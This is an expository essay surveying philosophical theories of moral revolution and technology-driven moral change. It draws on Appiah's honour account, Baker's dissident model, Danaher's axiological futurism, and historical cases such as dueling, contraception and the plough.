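# Theories of moral revolution and how AI may change human values

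## What moral revolutions are and what causes them

A moral revolution is a radical change in the moral beliefs and practices of a group or society. Common examples are the end of dueling among British gentlemen, the abolition of slavery, and the acceptance of homosexuality in many Western countries. The philosopher Kathryn Pyne Parsons used the term in 1974 to distinguish such changes from ordinary reform, but most of the literature appeared after Kwame Anthony Appiah published *The Honor Code* in 2010. Appiah traces moral revolutions to changes in what a group regards as honorable. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), Robert Baker traces them to dissidents who set out to replace one moral framework with another. Philosophers of technology have since drawn on both accounts to ask how new machines, and recently artificial intelligence, may change what people value.

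*Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, reports that several writers insist a moral revolution must change both belief and behavior. Changing belief alone is not enough. Educated Britons had known the case against dueling for centuries, yet gentlemen kept fighting duels. Changing behavior alone is not enough either, because if an occupying army banned a custom that people still admired, they would probably resume it once the army left.

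The change must also be collective, though nobody requires it to be unanimous. Dan Lowe, one of the philosophers in the survey, requires a "substantial majority" of a society, culture or subculture to accept a general moral belief that a similar majority used to reject. It is harder to say how deep the change must go, and Klenk and colleagues conclude that authors mean quite different things by "radical" and "fundamental". Baker speaks of an inversion, in which people come to deplore what they once commended, while Allen Buchanan looks for a change in ideas about which beings count morally at all. In several accounts, one sign of such a change is that people looking back find the old practice baffling and ask, as Appiah puts it, "What were we thinking?"

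### Honor and the end of the duel

In an interview with Big Think, Appiah defined honor as an entitlement to respect under some code. An honor code, then, is the set of shared rules that determine who in a group is entitled to respect and how a person can lose it. Appiah told Princeton Alumni Weekly that honor can align with morality but is not part of it. For example, a man may believe his honor requires something his religion forbids.

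The duel was such a case. The English aristocracy adopted it in the sixteenth century, along with Italian codes that set out when a duel was called for and who could fight one. A gentleman had to accept a proper challenge from another gentleman and ignore a challenge from anyone else, so dueling was a way to show who belonged to the class as well as a way to respond to insults.

Objections to dueling were older than dueling itself. Appiah (2012) recounts in *The Life of Honor* that the Church had condemned the duel's ancestor, trial by combat, as early as the ninth century, and that the Council of Trent condemned dueling again in 1563. Dueling was also illegal, and royal ministers such as Francis Bacon saw it as a challenge to the king's authority. Enlightenment critics added that it was irrational, because the outcome doesn't depend on who was in the wrong. Dueling continued anyway. In 1829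 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, met the Earl of Winchilsea with pistols because the earl had publicly accused him of dishonesty. Wellington fired and missed, and the earl shot into the air. If Wellington had killed the earl, he would have faced trial before the House of Lords and at the least lost his office, as a historian of slavery pointed out in a review of *The Honor Code* for The New York Review of Books.

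Dueling died out within a generation. Appiah's explanation begins with class. Businessmen and professional officials were displacing the landed aristocracy from the center of public life, and many of them saw the duel as another aristocratic pretension. Meanwhile, men in trade and the professions had begun to fight duels themselves, so dueling could no longer distinguish a gentleman. Bacon had predicted in 1614 that men of birth would give up the practice once barber-surgeons and butchers adopted it. In 1859 the Liberal politician Richard Cobden recalled that, much as Bacon had predicted, the upper classes promptly found dueling infamous after some linen drapers' assistants went out one Sunday morning to duel.

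The idea of a gentleman was changing as well. By 1852 Cardinal Newman could describe him as a man who never inflicts pain. In the same year two members of parliament fought what is often said to be England's last duel, after sharing the only taxi from the station to the field, and *The Times* made fun of them. The fear of losing respect had once driven men to fight, and now it kept them from fighting. (Later writers have given the pistol a share in this story too.)

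Moral argument still has a role in Appiah's account, because contempt hurts only people who share the standard behind it, and that standard may well be a moral one. The summary of the book on Appiah's website makes a stronger claim, that practices disappear "only when they come into conflict with honor." The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the evidence supported less than that. The shift in social class may simply have given the old moral and legal arguments a force they had lacked, and Appiah says little about where the new code of honor came from or whether it lasted. The case of dueling alone is not enough to show which reading is right, because under both of them dueling should end when the class structure changes.

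Footbinding in China ended after national honor came into conflict with family honor. For centuries upper-class parents had crushed their daughters' feet to guarantee the girls' chastity and secure them a good marriage, and so protect the family's honor. Critics had deplored the pain almost from the start, and the Manchu emperors occasionally tried to eradicate the custom. Then, after decades of military defeat by Western powers and Japan, scholar-officials such as Kang Youwei began to argue that bound feet made China a laughingstock abroad. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, according to a study the same reviewer quotes, the rate of binding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Honor was probably not the only cause here either, because Kang also made what was probably a new argument, that mothers with bound feet bore weak children who could not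 compete with foreigners.

Appiah argues that British workers, who were neither slaves nor slave owners, opposed Atlantic slavery to defend their own honor rather than the slaves' dignity. They were coming to take pride in manual labor, and slavery in the West Indies and the United States associated that labor with a dishonored class. About 1.5 million Britons signed petitions for emancipation in the final months of the campaign that ended colonial slavery in 1833. A generation later, working-class opinion helped keep Britain from recognizing the Confederacy during the American Civil War.

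Appiah's theory is weakest in a premise it depends on, that the moral arguments had been around for a long time and had failed. The reviewer objects that this is largely untrue of slavery. Societies around the world had accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest, John Locke defended it in the New World, and the Quakers remained deeply involved in slaveholding and slave trading until 1758–1761. Large numbers of people first met antislavery arguments in the late eighteenth century, and the first antislavery societies date from 1775 onward. If so, the arguments reached a wide audience at about the same time as the movement began, as one would expect if they were a major cause of it.

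In a 2016 article, Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell accept Appiah's history but reject his distinction between honor and morality. They regard honor as itself a moral emotion, one that recognizes a person's standing. They also stress consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they are treating like cases differently and feel pressed to stop. British workers already believed that slavery was wrong. On this account, they were moved to protest because they could not consistently demand respect for labor at home and remain indifferent to its degradation in America. Klenk and colleagues point out that Kumar and Campbell do not present such reasoning as the typical cause of moral revolutions, or as an especially powerful one. Cecilie Eriksen doubts that any short list of causes will cover all cases, because law, schooling and other areas of life change in different ways. Her position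 seems safer, given how differently honor operates even in Appiah's own three examples.

### Baker's dissidents

Baker starts from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the term "paradigm shift". In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time working within a paradigm, a general way of seeing their subject that gives them their problems and standards of evidence. Occasionally they encounter an anomaly, a finding that the paradigm cannot accommodate. If anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and its members may adopt a rival paradigm, as astronomers did when they replaced an Earth-centered system with a sun-centered one. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral standard for comparing them. Even the meanings of words change between paradigms. The word "planet" once meant a star that wandered across the sky and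 came to mean a body that orbits the sun.

Baker applies this to morals. A moral paradigm, in his sense, is the framework of standards for character and conduct that members of a community internalize and use to praise and blame one another. McCullough, in a review of *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, describes the process in five steps. First, dissidents identify an anomaly, some conduct or character that the current paradigm handles badly, and develop new concepts to deal with it. Second, they spread these ideas. Third, the ideas enter social rules and laws. Fourth, the community comes to accept them. Fifth, it stops using the old moral vocabulary. Baker also lists thirteen characteristics that a change must have to count as a revolution.

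One of Baker's main cases is the campaign that made abortion immoral in the United States. Before the nineteenth century, the dividing line was quickening, when a pregnant woman first feels the fetus move. A Massachusetts court confirmed in 1812 that the law did not apply to abortion before quickening, and courts rarely heard such cases before 1850, according to a history at History News Network. He describes early abortion in this period as "sinless, guiltless, and legally tolerated."

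The microscope and the stethoscope helped to undermine the line at quickening, when the mother first feels the fetus move. Baker counts both among medicine's "morally disruptive technologies" in an earlier book, *Before Bioethics* (2013), as summarized by Public Discourse. Embryologists studied early development under the microscope, and physicians brought the stethoscope into prenatal care. The stethoscope in particular changed how doctors perceived the fetus before quickening. They came to think of it as an independent human being that develops continuously. Quickening had no special importance in the new embryology, so it was an anomaly that law and custom based a grave moral distinction on it.

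The law changed because physicians organized, not because of the instruments. The surgeon Horatio Storer led a campaign that *Horatio Robinson Storer (1830–1922)*, a biographical article from Arizona State University, calls the Physicians' Crusade Against Abortion. In 1857 the American Medical Association complained that even mothers believed the fetus was not alive until after quickening. Over the following decades quickening lost its legal and moral importance, and early abortion became a form of homicide in the new paradigm. Baker attributes the change to this campaign rather than to the religions opposed to abortion.

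The case fits the five steps well, but it raises doubts about the dissidents' motives. In Baker's model, according to Klenk and colleagues, material and political interests cannot explain what the dissidents do. However, the legal scholar Michael Thomson links elite practitioners' campaign against quickening to their professional claims. Doctors who fought for the fetus may also have been fighting for the standing of their profession, and historians cannot always distinguish the two motives from the surviving evidence.

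Baker calls what happened next a counterrevolution, a change in which dissidents attack the dominant paradigm by reviving an older or weaker one. Feminists argued from a woman's right to control her own body, and in 1973 the Supreme Court accepted much of their case in *Roe v. Wade*. McCullough complains that Baker stopped too soon, since the Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* had already gutted *Roe*.

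### Revolution, reform and drift

Baker distinguishes moral revolution from moral reform and moral drift by whether anyone intended the change and whether it replaced the underlying paradigm. In a moral revolution, dissidents intend to replace the paradigm and succeed. Moral reformers intend to change certain rules but leave the paradigm in place. Moral drift is change that nobody intended, and it may alter the paradigm or only the rules.

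In *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher discusses Baker's examples. The example of a moral revolution is the gay rights movement, in which activists campaigned to replace a paradigm that treated homosexuality as deviant with one that left people free to express their sexuality.

The example of reform is the change in British attitudes to children born outside marriage. The law had denied these children inheritance rights, and their mothers often ended up in workhouses. After the First World War, in which many men died before they could marry the mothers of their children, a national council for these families campaigned for new laws. It won state support for the children, penalties for fathers who did not pay, a ban on sending the mothers to the workhouse, and legitimacy for children whose parents later married. The council argued that the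 children were innocent but did not dispute that their mothers had sinned, so the paradigm of female chastity survived.

Americans also stopped stigmatizing illegitimacy, but without a comparable campaign. Divorce became easier and more common, contraception spread, attitudes to sex outside marriage relaxed, and some children of unmarried mothers, such as Marilyn Monroe, became famous. As the ideal of chastity faded, people stopped classifying children as illegitimate. Baker calls this change drift, even though it went deeper than the British one, at least at first.

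Danaher doubts that these boundaries hold. Baker never defines a paradigm precisely enough to tell it from a rule, so the same change can be classed as a revolution or a reform. The ban on homosexuality may have been a rule that followed from a wider paradigm, the belief that what is natural is good. Many activists replied that they were born gay, which accepts that paradigm and disputes only its application, so by Baker's test they would be reformers. Other activists appealed to the ideal of personal freedom, but that wasn't new either, since it goes back at least to Locke. Conversely, removing the stigma on illegitimate children might have been a revolution. A society could pity unmarried mothers and still despise their children for the sins of the father, so the stigma on the children might have been a paradigm of its own.

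Baker's readers unintentionally support Danaher's point by classifying the same case differently. Danaher classifies the British illegitimacy case as reform, while McCullough classifies illegitimacy in both countries as drift and gives the American campaigns against dueling as Baker's example of reform.

Danaher also objects to Baker's use of the word "drift". Biologists use it for change that happens by chance, in contrast to natural selection, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without anyone intending it. Baker uses the word for every unintended change and so loses the distinction between chance and adaptation. For example, the taboo on sex outside marriage may have weakened because contraception made such sex less risky, which would be an unintended change but not a random one. Danaher would drop the requirement that a moral revolution be intended, call the American change revolutionary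 if Baker has described it correctly, and rank moral changes by degree.

An older objection is that Kuhn's concepts do not transfer from science to morality. Palmer and Schagrin raised it in 1978 in reply to Parsons, who had modeled moral revolutions on Kuhn's work four years earlier. They argued that scientists in a field form a small professional community with shared aims and assumptions, which allow an anomaly to stand out and can lead to a crisis. Morality belongs to everyone, and even professional ethicists do not share aims and assumptions in this way. Baker mentions this critique but does not answer it.

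Nigel Pleasants develops the idea of "normal morality" in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2018), an article that shares its title with Baker's book. Klenk and colleagues describe how he uses the idea against Palmer and Schagrin. He argues that they held an outdated and overly strict picture of normal science and looked for the moral paradigm in the wrong place. In his view, it lies in the everyday practice of ordinary people, who mostly agree on which acts are plainly wrong and judge new cases by their likeness to these. This reply works only as far as people do agree, and how far they do is an empirical question that remains in dispute. The reply also leaves a gap that *Understanding Robert Baker*, a research abstract from the University of Queensland, identifies in Baker's theory. Moral communities have no agreed equivalent of the check astronomers can make on whether a new paradigm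 predicts better than the old one.

### Speed, intention and progress

Appiah calls a revolution "a large change in a small time", and his cases fit that description. Baker allows many generations to pass between a dissident's first idea and a change in how the community behaves, and Pleasants thinks that revolutions usually proceed slowly and piecemeal. Klenk and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because the challenge to a moral code can build for a long time before behavior changes suddenly. Footbinding, for example, had critics for most of a thousand years before it disappeared over about thirty years.

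The disagreement over intention has larger consequences. Baker counts a change as a moral revolution only if dissidents intended it. Pleasants also gives dissidents a leading role, and adds that the lack of an alternative paradigm can hold a revolution back. Eriksen accepts unintended revolutions, and Appiah does not present the end of dueling as planned. This choice of definition matters a great deal for technology, because people who invent a device seldom mean to change morals with it. The first person to use a stethoscope, for example, was not campaigning against abortion. If physicians had never organized against abortion and opinion had shifted anyway, Baker would have to call the result drift, even if it had changed American morals just as much.

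Writers also differ over whether a moral revolution has to be an improvement. Pleasants ties the concept to progress, but Baker, Eriksen and Danaher do not. In *Principles and Duties* (2022), Baker discusses the difficult case of medical ethics in Nazi Germany. German physicians of the period had a medical ethics, which medical schools taught, and Baker's sources include Rudolf Ramm's 1943 textbook on the duties of doctors. Baker suggests that the adoption of such an ethics can count as a bad moral revolution. He denies that any single set of moral norms holds for all times and places, but he thinks that morality has a common purpose, to help people cooperate and to limit conflict, and that Nazi medical ethics failed by that measure.

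A critic could ask why that purpose should be the measure, since a community can cooperate smoothly in persecuting outsiders. Still, Baker's usage is more practical than Pleasants's, because an observer can use it to identify a moral revolution while it is happening, before anyone can know whether the change is for the better. It also corrects a bias in the evidence, since nearly all the examples in this literature are changes that the authors welcome. Klenk and colleagues suspect that this is due more to how the authors chose their cases than to history.

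## How technology changes moral norms

Baker reserves "moral revolution" for intended change, so philosophers of technology use other terms for cases where an invention unsettles a society's norms. Many of these philosophers belong to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a research programme that the Dutch education ministry and the national research council fund. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023), by van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, describes such technologies as those that challenge institutions, practices, beliefs and concepts. For example, people may be unsure whether to classify a humanoid robot as a person or a machine.

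In business, a "disruptive" technology overturns a market, as small floppy disks did. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, uses the word for technologies that upset a stable state of affairs in social life more broadly. Hopster lists seven features that make a technology more disruptive, though it need not have them all: its effects go deep, spread across many areas of life, arouse strong feelings, raise moral problems, are hard to foresee, come quickly and are hard to reverse. The floppy disk was only slightly disruptive in this sense because it changed an industry without challenging any basic concept, whereas an artificial womb could upset family structures and gender roles. A technology can also be very important without being disruptive. Modern cities depend on wastewater treatment, but it mostly keeps existing practices going.

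Even a very disruptive technology need not produce a moral revolution. In a moral revolution, one settled moral outlook replaces another. Technomoral disruption is a state in which technology has undermined established moral norms and no new ones have clearly emerged. Disruption may end in a revolution, but people may also return to their old norms or stay divided.

Hopster follows Baker in linking "revolution" to mainly intentional changes. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, drop that condition. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in the morally significant practices of a group or society in which technology plays a noteworthy role. They include technologies that merely enable or trigger a change, and they deny that technology ever determines morality by itself. They don't specify how large a role must be to count as noteworthy,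 so the scope of their definition depends largely on their four cases.

### Pistols

According to Appiah, British aristocrats gave up dueling partly because men of lower rank had taken it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made dueling accessible to those men. For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, gentlemen dueled with swords, and a small difference in skill could decide the fight. Aristocrats, unlike most other men, generally owned swords and had learned to fence in their youth. Pistols took less practice and were easier to obtain, so businessmen and tradesmen could now fight duels, and the custom lost its exclusiveness.

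Pistols also made dueling less deadly. Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, found that injuries and deaths in London duels fell significantly between 1660 and 1800, as pistols replaced swords and new conventions took hold. Early pistols often missed, and custom discouraged the sights and rifled barrels that would have made them more accurate. Few men carried pistols, so friends could try to settle the quarrel while the duelists fetched them. Duelists could agree in advance to stop after a fixed number of shots. A man could also prove his courage by facing his opponent's fire and then shooting into the air, as Winchilsea did against Wellington in 1829.

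However, Shoemaker rejects the idea that dueling declined because it spread down the social scale. The vast majority of London duelists were gentlemen in both 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, although the share of other men rose. He thinks dueling declined because the ideal of a gentleman became gentler, and because lawsuits and newspaper statements gave men better ways to defend their reputations. Corfield (2019), in *Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, adds that when the custom was disappearing in the early nineteenth century, duelists were mostly young men of the elite with a military background. This fits poorly with Hopster and colleagues' account, since one would expect the most tradesmen just before the end if dueling declined by spreading down the social scale.

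Their thesis could still be right if a few notorious cases were enough to embarrass the upper classes, as Cobden's story about the linen drapers' assistants suggests. Duels were rare enough for a few to stand out. According to Corfield, Shoemaker identified only 236 in London over about 170 years. Still, there is much better evidence that pistols changed how men dueled than that they changed who dueled.

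### The pill

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) cites estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. Couples could have sex for pleasure at far lower risk, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma. As people stopped tying sex so closely to reproduction, it also became harder to argue that homosexual relations were wrong because they could not produce children.

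Hopster and colleagues report that the number of people using contraception worldwide rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million by the mid-1990s. They also report that the share of Americans who called premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent by the 2010s.

These figures do not establish that contraception changed sexual morality. The number of users is a worldwide figure that includes condoms and sterilization, while the survey is American and starts a decade after the pill arrived. People who already accepted premarital sex had more reason to use contraception, so changing attitudes may have increased contraceptive use rather than the reverse. Sexual morality may also have changed because more women were taking paid jobs and individualism was growing. Some scholars date a first sexual revolution to the 1920s, long before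 the pill, although they too give contraception a large part in it. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) calls the pill's effect on sexual morality "alleged". Hopster and colleagues claim only that the change would have been difficult without contraceptives, which is easier to defend.

In the 1950s, Margaret Sanger's birth control organization and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded research that led to the pill, so people much like Baker's dissidents had a part in this revolution. Some of its effects were probably unplanned. Danaher and Sætra report Marina Adshade's argument that once sex outside marriage became acceptable, some couples had it without contraception or with contraception that failed. More unmarried women then had children, and the stigma on such births weakened. If she is right, the American change in attitudes to illegitimacy, which Baker calls drift,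 was partly a by-product of a technology that campaigners had funded.

### The plough

The plough is the oldest of the four cases and has the best statistical evidence. In societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, men and women generally shared the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to do while looking after children, so in plough societies men tended to work in the fields and women in the home. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested whether this old division of labor still affects what people believe about women.

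"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" compared the descendants of plough farmers with other people across countries, across districts within a country, and across ethnic groups within a district. The plough farmers' descendants held less equal views about gender roles, and women in these groups took less part in paid work, politics and business.

Such a comparison could mislead, because societies that already favored men may have been more likely to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore used differences in how well local geography and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing. This method assumes that these conditions affect how people view women today only through their influence on whether a society adopted the plough. The results agreed with those of the simpler comparison. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States.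 Among people born and raised in the same country, those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal beliefs about men and women, which suggests that families pass these norms on.

Hopster and colleagues describe the effects as relatively small but highly robust. The link remains after controlling for income, religion, family structure, inheritance rules and other factors, many of which also have an effect.

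They also doubt that the plough caused a revolution. Nobody knows what norms plough societies had before they adopted it. They may have been fairly egalitarian hunter-gatherers, or herders who already ranked men above women. So the evidence that plough societies came to differ from others doesn't show that they replaced one moral outlook with another. The change was also slow, and no dissidents campaigned for it, so neither Appiah nor Baker would readily call it a revolution.

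### Meat substitutes

The fourth case is a revolution that may still be under way. Western attitudes to animals have changed a great deal since Descartes described animals as automatons, and in a 2015 American poll nearly a third of people said that animals should have the same rights as humans. Behavior had changed much less when Hopster and colleagues wrote in 2022, as meat production in Europe and North America had been rising since the 1960s.

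Pleasants argues from the abolition of slavery that critics of an institution are much more effective when they can point to a workable alternative that is already available and would not leave people much worse off. Without one, in his view, their objections are merely moralistic. For slavery, the alternative was wage labor. Plant-based meat, or meat grown from animal cells, could play the same part in ending factory farming.

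Vegetarianism is a problem for this argument, because it has long been available, yet many meat eaters have not adopted it. Pleasants could reply that people who enjoy meat feel worse off without it, and many find the substitutes disappointing in taste and texture. Hopster and colleagues expect that a tasty, affordable substitute would make moral change more likely, though not inevitable.

Rising meat production does not refute that forecast, since the forecast depends on a substitute that meat eaters like and can afford. A sharp fall in production would not be enough to confirm it either, because people might switch to the substitute for its lower price without coming to think worse of factory farming.

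### Five roles and six mechanisms

Hopster and colleagues use these cases to identify five roles that technology can play in moral change. It can change what people can do, as the pistol did for men who could not fence. It can also change payoffs, which include anything that people value, such as money, safety or honor. Some people already believe that a practice is wrong but think they would lose too much by giving it up, and a better alternative lets them act on that belief. Others have never asked whether the practice is wrong because it seemed unavoidable, and an alternative may prompt them to ask.

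Technology can destabilize an entrenched norm. Pistols, for example, may have destabilized the norm of dueling by opening duels to outsiders. Technology can also create a niche, a set of conditions in which some norms are more likely to last than others. Plough societies could grow more food if men worked the fields and women worked at home, so norms that favored this arrangement tended to persist. Other customs then reinforced these norms. Plough societies were more likely to adopt dowries, which the bride's parents pay, and this strengthened the preference for sons. Technology can also help campaigners or help their opponents repress them. Animal activists secretly film conditions on farms, for example, while the farming industry uses cameras and sensors to police the activists.

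Danaher and Sætra identify six mechanisms by which technology changes moral norms and sort them into three groups by what it affects in people's lives. Decisional mechanisms affect the choices people make, relational ones affect how they deal with one another, and perceptual ones affect how they see a situation.

| Group | What technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional | The options people have | Ventilators can preserve organs after a patient's brain has stopped working |
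| Decisional | The costs of a choice | Contraception lowers the risk of pregnancy |
| Relational | Whom people can form relationships with | The internet connects people who live far apart |
| Relational | What people expect of one another | Workers with smartphones feel obliged to answer email promptly |
| Relational | The balance of power | Car buyers can compare prices online, and sellers bargain more honestly |
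| Perceptual | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound images present the fetus as a separate being |

Both lists include the ways technology gives people new options and makes existing ones easier or harder to choose. Danaher and Sætra focus more on relationships and perception, while Hopster and colleagues say more about how norms break down or persist over long periods. Neither list helps much in predicting which way a norm will move. For example, some researchers think that washing machines and other household appliances freed women to take jobs, and that people then came to expect women to work outside the home. Others think that the machines raised standards of cleanliness and so kept women at home doing more laundry.

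van de Poel explains why prediction is so hard. There are no general laws of value change, and no single force drives every case, so a mechanism that operated in one case may be absent from the next. He also draws on work by Cristina Bicchieri that points to a step missing from both lists. People may follow a norm that they privately dislike because they believe that everyone else supports it. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for example, surveys find low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread. A technology could therefore change what most people privately believe and still leave the norm in place.

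### Concepts and moral uncertainty

Danaher and Sætra treat the mechanical ventilator as a technology that added an option. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that the new option does not fully explain the moral change. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had permanently stopped, and doctors did not know whether to treat such a patient as alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what became known as brain death. The new concept gave doctors a moral justification for disconnecting these patients and taking their organs for transplant. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink call this role of concepts conceptual mediation. They think concepts shape the moral effects of all six mechanisms on the list, so they do not add conceptual mediation as a seventh.

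A new concept can also protect an old norm. Both before and after 1968, doctors accepted that they could remove organs only after a donor had died. But after 1968 the definition of death included patients whom doctors would previously have regarded as alive.

It is less clear that every moral change requires people to apply a moral concept. Smartphone owners came to expect quick replies from one another, perhaps without thinking of a reply as a duty. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find it plausible that such a change becomes moral only when people apply a concept like duty to it, but do not try to prove this.

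In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) ask why some technologies cause deep confusion while others change norms quietly. According to an earlier theory by Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues, technology upsets people's moral routines, and people then argue until they form new routines or return to the old ones. Nickel and colleagues object that people can change their routines without much turmoil, as when they move to another country. A technology can also disturb people before anyone has used it, as a chip for choosing a child's characteristics might.

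Their own explanation is moral uncertainty, in which people no longer know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. People find this distressing and respond with moral inquiry, a shared search for values and concepts that fit. Doctors went through such a period before they had the concept of brain death. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who described comatose patients in 1955, said doctors had no language for them. In 1957 anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, but he left it to doctors to define death. Two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his statement about when doctors could stop treatment.

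Nickel and colleagues use the term "differential disruption" for the way a technology raises different questions for different groups. When home pregnancy tests appeared in the late 1970s, many women were glad to learn the result in private, while doctors worried that women would misread it. The pill made American students question their attitudes to casual sex, and some doctors doubted that prescribing it for social reasons counted as medical treatment. Many Black women wanted to control their fertility but distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of coercion. Nickel and colleagues do not count carmakers' software for cheating emissions tests as a moral disruption, because it provoked outrage but little uncertainty.

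This explanation is partly circular. Nickel and colleagues define disruption as an attempt to close a gap in people's moral understanding, so they are bound to find uncertainty wherever they find disruption. Their claim about differences between groups is more informative, because researchers can compare the people who become uncertain with those who use a technology and those who control access to it. However, all three of their main cases come from twentieth-century medicine. Nickel and colleagues suggest that social media may disrupt morals differently, by dividing people into groups that no longer take part in a shared inquiry. They also leave open how best to anticipate such disruption.

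## Danaher's method for studying the future of values

Danaher argues in *Axiological Futurism* (2021) that human values will probably change again, as they have throughout history. He thinks forecasts about technology often make the mistake of assuming that values will stay much the same while machines change enormously. People who worry about superintelligent AI, for example, want to protect human flourishing, but they often assume that future people will understand flourishing as they do. In *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2023), Danaher makes a similar point about the European Union, where people mostly debate whether a new technology is compatible with dignity, freedom and equality, and treat those values as fixed. Yet in Ireland, where Danaher grew up, the Catholic social morality of his parents' youth has lost much of its influence in about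 fifty years.

"Axiological futurism" is Danaher's term for the systematic study of how axiologies, or systems of values, could change. Researchers can ask how values are likely to change or how they should change. Danaher argues that even people who believe in eternal moral truths have a reason to study this, since human beliefs about those truths have clearly changed.

### Possible values and what changes them

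Danaher calls the set of all possible axiologies the "axiological possibility space." Each axiology has four parts: a list of what is good and bad, a view of who counts morally, a ranking of these goods and beings, and an attitude toward what is valuable, such as maximizing or protecting it. For example, two societies could both value pleasure and knowledge but disagree about which is more important or whether the pleasure of animals counts.

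An axiology changes when people widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, add or remove goods and bads, or change the ranking. Danaher thinks the end of slavery either widened the circle or raised the rank of people who already counted for something. The rise of fascism did the reverse. When people in industrial societies stopped thinking of premarital sex as bad, they removed it from the list of bads. None of these three changes involves the fourth part of an axiology, attitude, which Danaher suspects may belong to the theory of right action instead.

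Danaher mostly leaves that theory aside. In his view, people must know what is good and who can be harmed before they can decide how to act. Someone who thinks animals cannot be harmed will see no direct moral question in how to treat them. Followers of Kant may reply that duties come first and shape what people value. Danaher does not try to settle the dispute.

He divides the causes of change into intellectual and material drivers. Intellectual drivers include new arguments, but also persuasion that has little to do with reasons, as when people copy someone they find attractive. Material drivers are changes in living conditions, including new technology. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, since machines reduced the need for slave labor. (The six mechanisms that he and Sætra later described explain this material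 side in more detail.)

Most changes probably involve both kinds of driver. Danaher believes that contraception helped to change sexual morality in Ireland, but Irish law banned its sale until a court recognized a right to marital privacy. Contraception could not have much effect until the law changed, and campaigners or a more permissive culture may have helped to change the law.

Danaher takes only a few points from Appiah. He cites *The Honor Code* as evidence that moral attitudes have changed dramatically and that persuasion other than moral argument can help change them. He also uses it as an example of how historians can trace the causes of such changes, in this case to new ideas of honor. However, he doesn't treat honor as a general cause of moral change, and his model doesn't include it.

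### Logical, causal and collective methods

Danaher groups his methods into three families. Logical methods map the different forms that a value can take. His simplest example is equality, which can mean equality of opportunity or equality of outcome. An axiology can give high or low importance to each, which produces four possibilities:

| | Equal outcomes matter a lot | Equal outcomes matter little |
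|---|---|---|
| **Equal opportunity matters a lot** | Anyone can enter any occupation, and incomes are similar | Anyone can enter any occupation, but incomes differ widely |
| **Equal opportunity matters little** | People inherit their occupations, but incomes are similar | People inherit their occupations, and incomes differ widely |

If a caste society came to believe that careers should be open to everyone, but still saw nothing wrong with large differences in pay, it would move from the bottom right of the table to the top right.

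Researchers can add dimensions for freedom, well-being and other values, though some combinations may be impossible, such as maximizing both freedom and equality. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. Danaher told Vilaça and Karasinski about work by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who trace all morality to seven basic problems of cooperation. Curry's group arrived at just over 2,000 possible moral systems, and more if people combine solutions to different problems. Most people find it hard to picture more than two or three dimensions, so Danaher expects researchers to need computers.

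Researchers use causal methods to find what moves a society from one axiology to another. Nobody can run an experiment on a whole civilization, so they rely on history, comparisons between cultures, and small experiments. Communities that encounter a technology earlier than others may also give early evidence of how values respond. For example, Japan uses robots more widely than most Western countries, and poorer communities experience more surveillance by algorithms than richer ones.

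Danaher's main example of an experiment is the Moral Machine, in which researchers at MIT asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. The answers showed that cultures differ in how they rank people's lives. But the experiment covered only one technology and one kind of dilemma, and it recorded opinions at a single time, so it provides more evidence about how values vary between cultures than about how they change.

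Collective methods are ways for groups to do this work. Danaher thinks that individual authors tend to follow one technology to one conclusion, as George Orwell did with surveillance in *1984*. But in groups, some members may dominate the discussion or keep quiet. In an earlier project on government by algorithm, Danaher and his colleagues therefore divided the work into phases. Participants first produced as many ideas as they could, then criticized and added to them, and finally agreed on a list of research questions.

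### From energy to intelligence

Danaher illustrates axiological futurism by adapting a theory from the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris. Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy shapes its values, especially those about equality and violence.

Foragers cannot control their food supply, so they share what they find and tend to be fairly equal. They accept some violence in settling disputes and competing with rival groups. Farmers control land and pass it on within the family. Before mechanization, they relied on heavy manual labor, often by slaves, and came to regard differences of rank and wealth as justified. They valued female sexual purity because it secured inheritance, and discouraged private violence because farming requires order. Fossil fuels allowed large, specialized populations to live close together. People in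 these societies tend to favor political and gender equality, accept more inequality of wealth, and strongly disapprove of violence.

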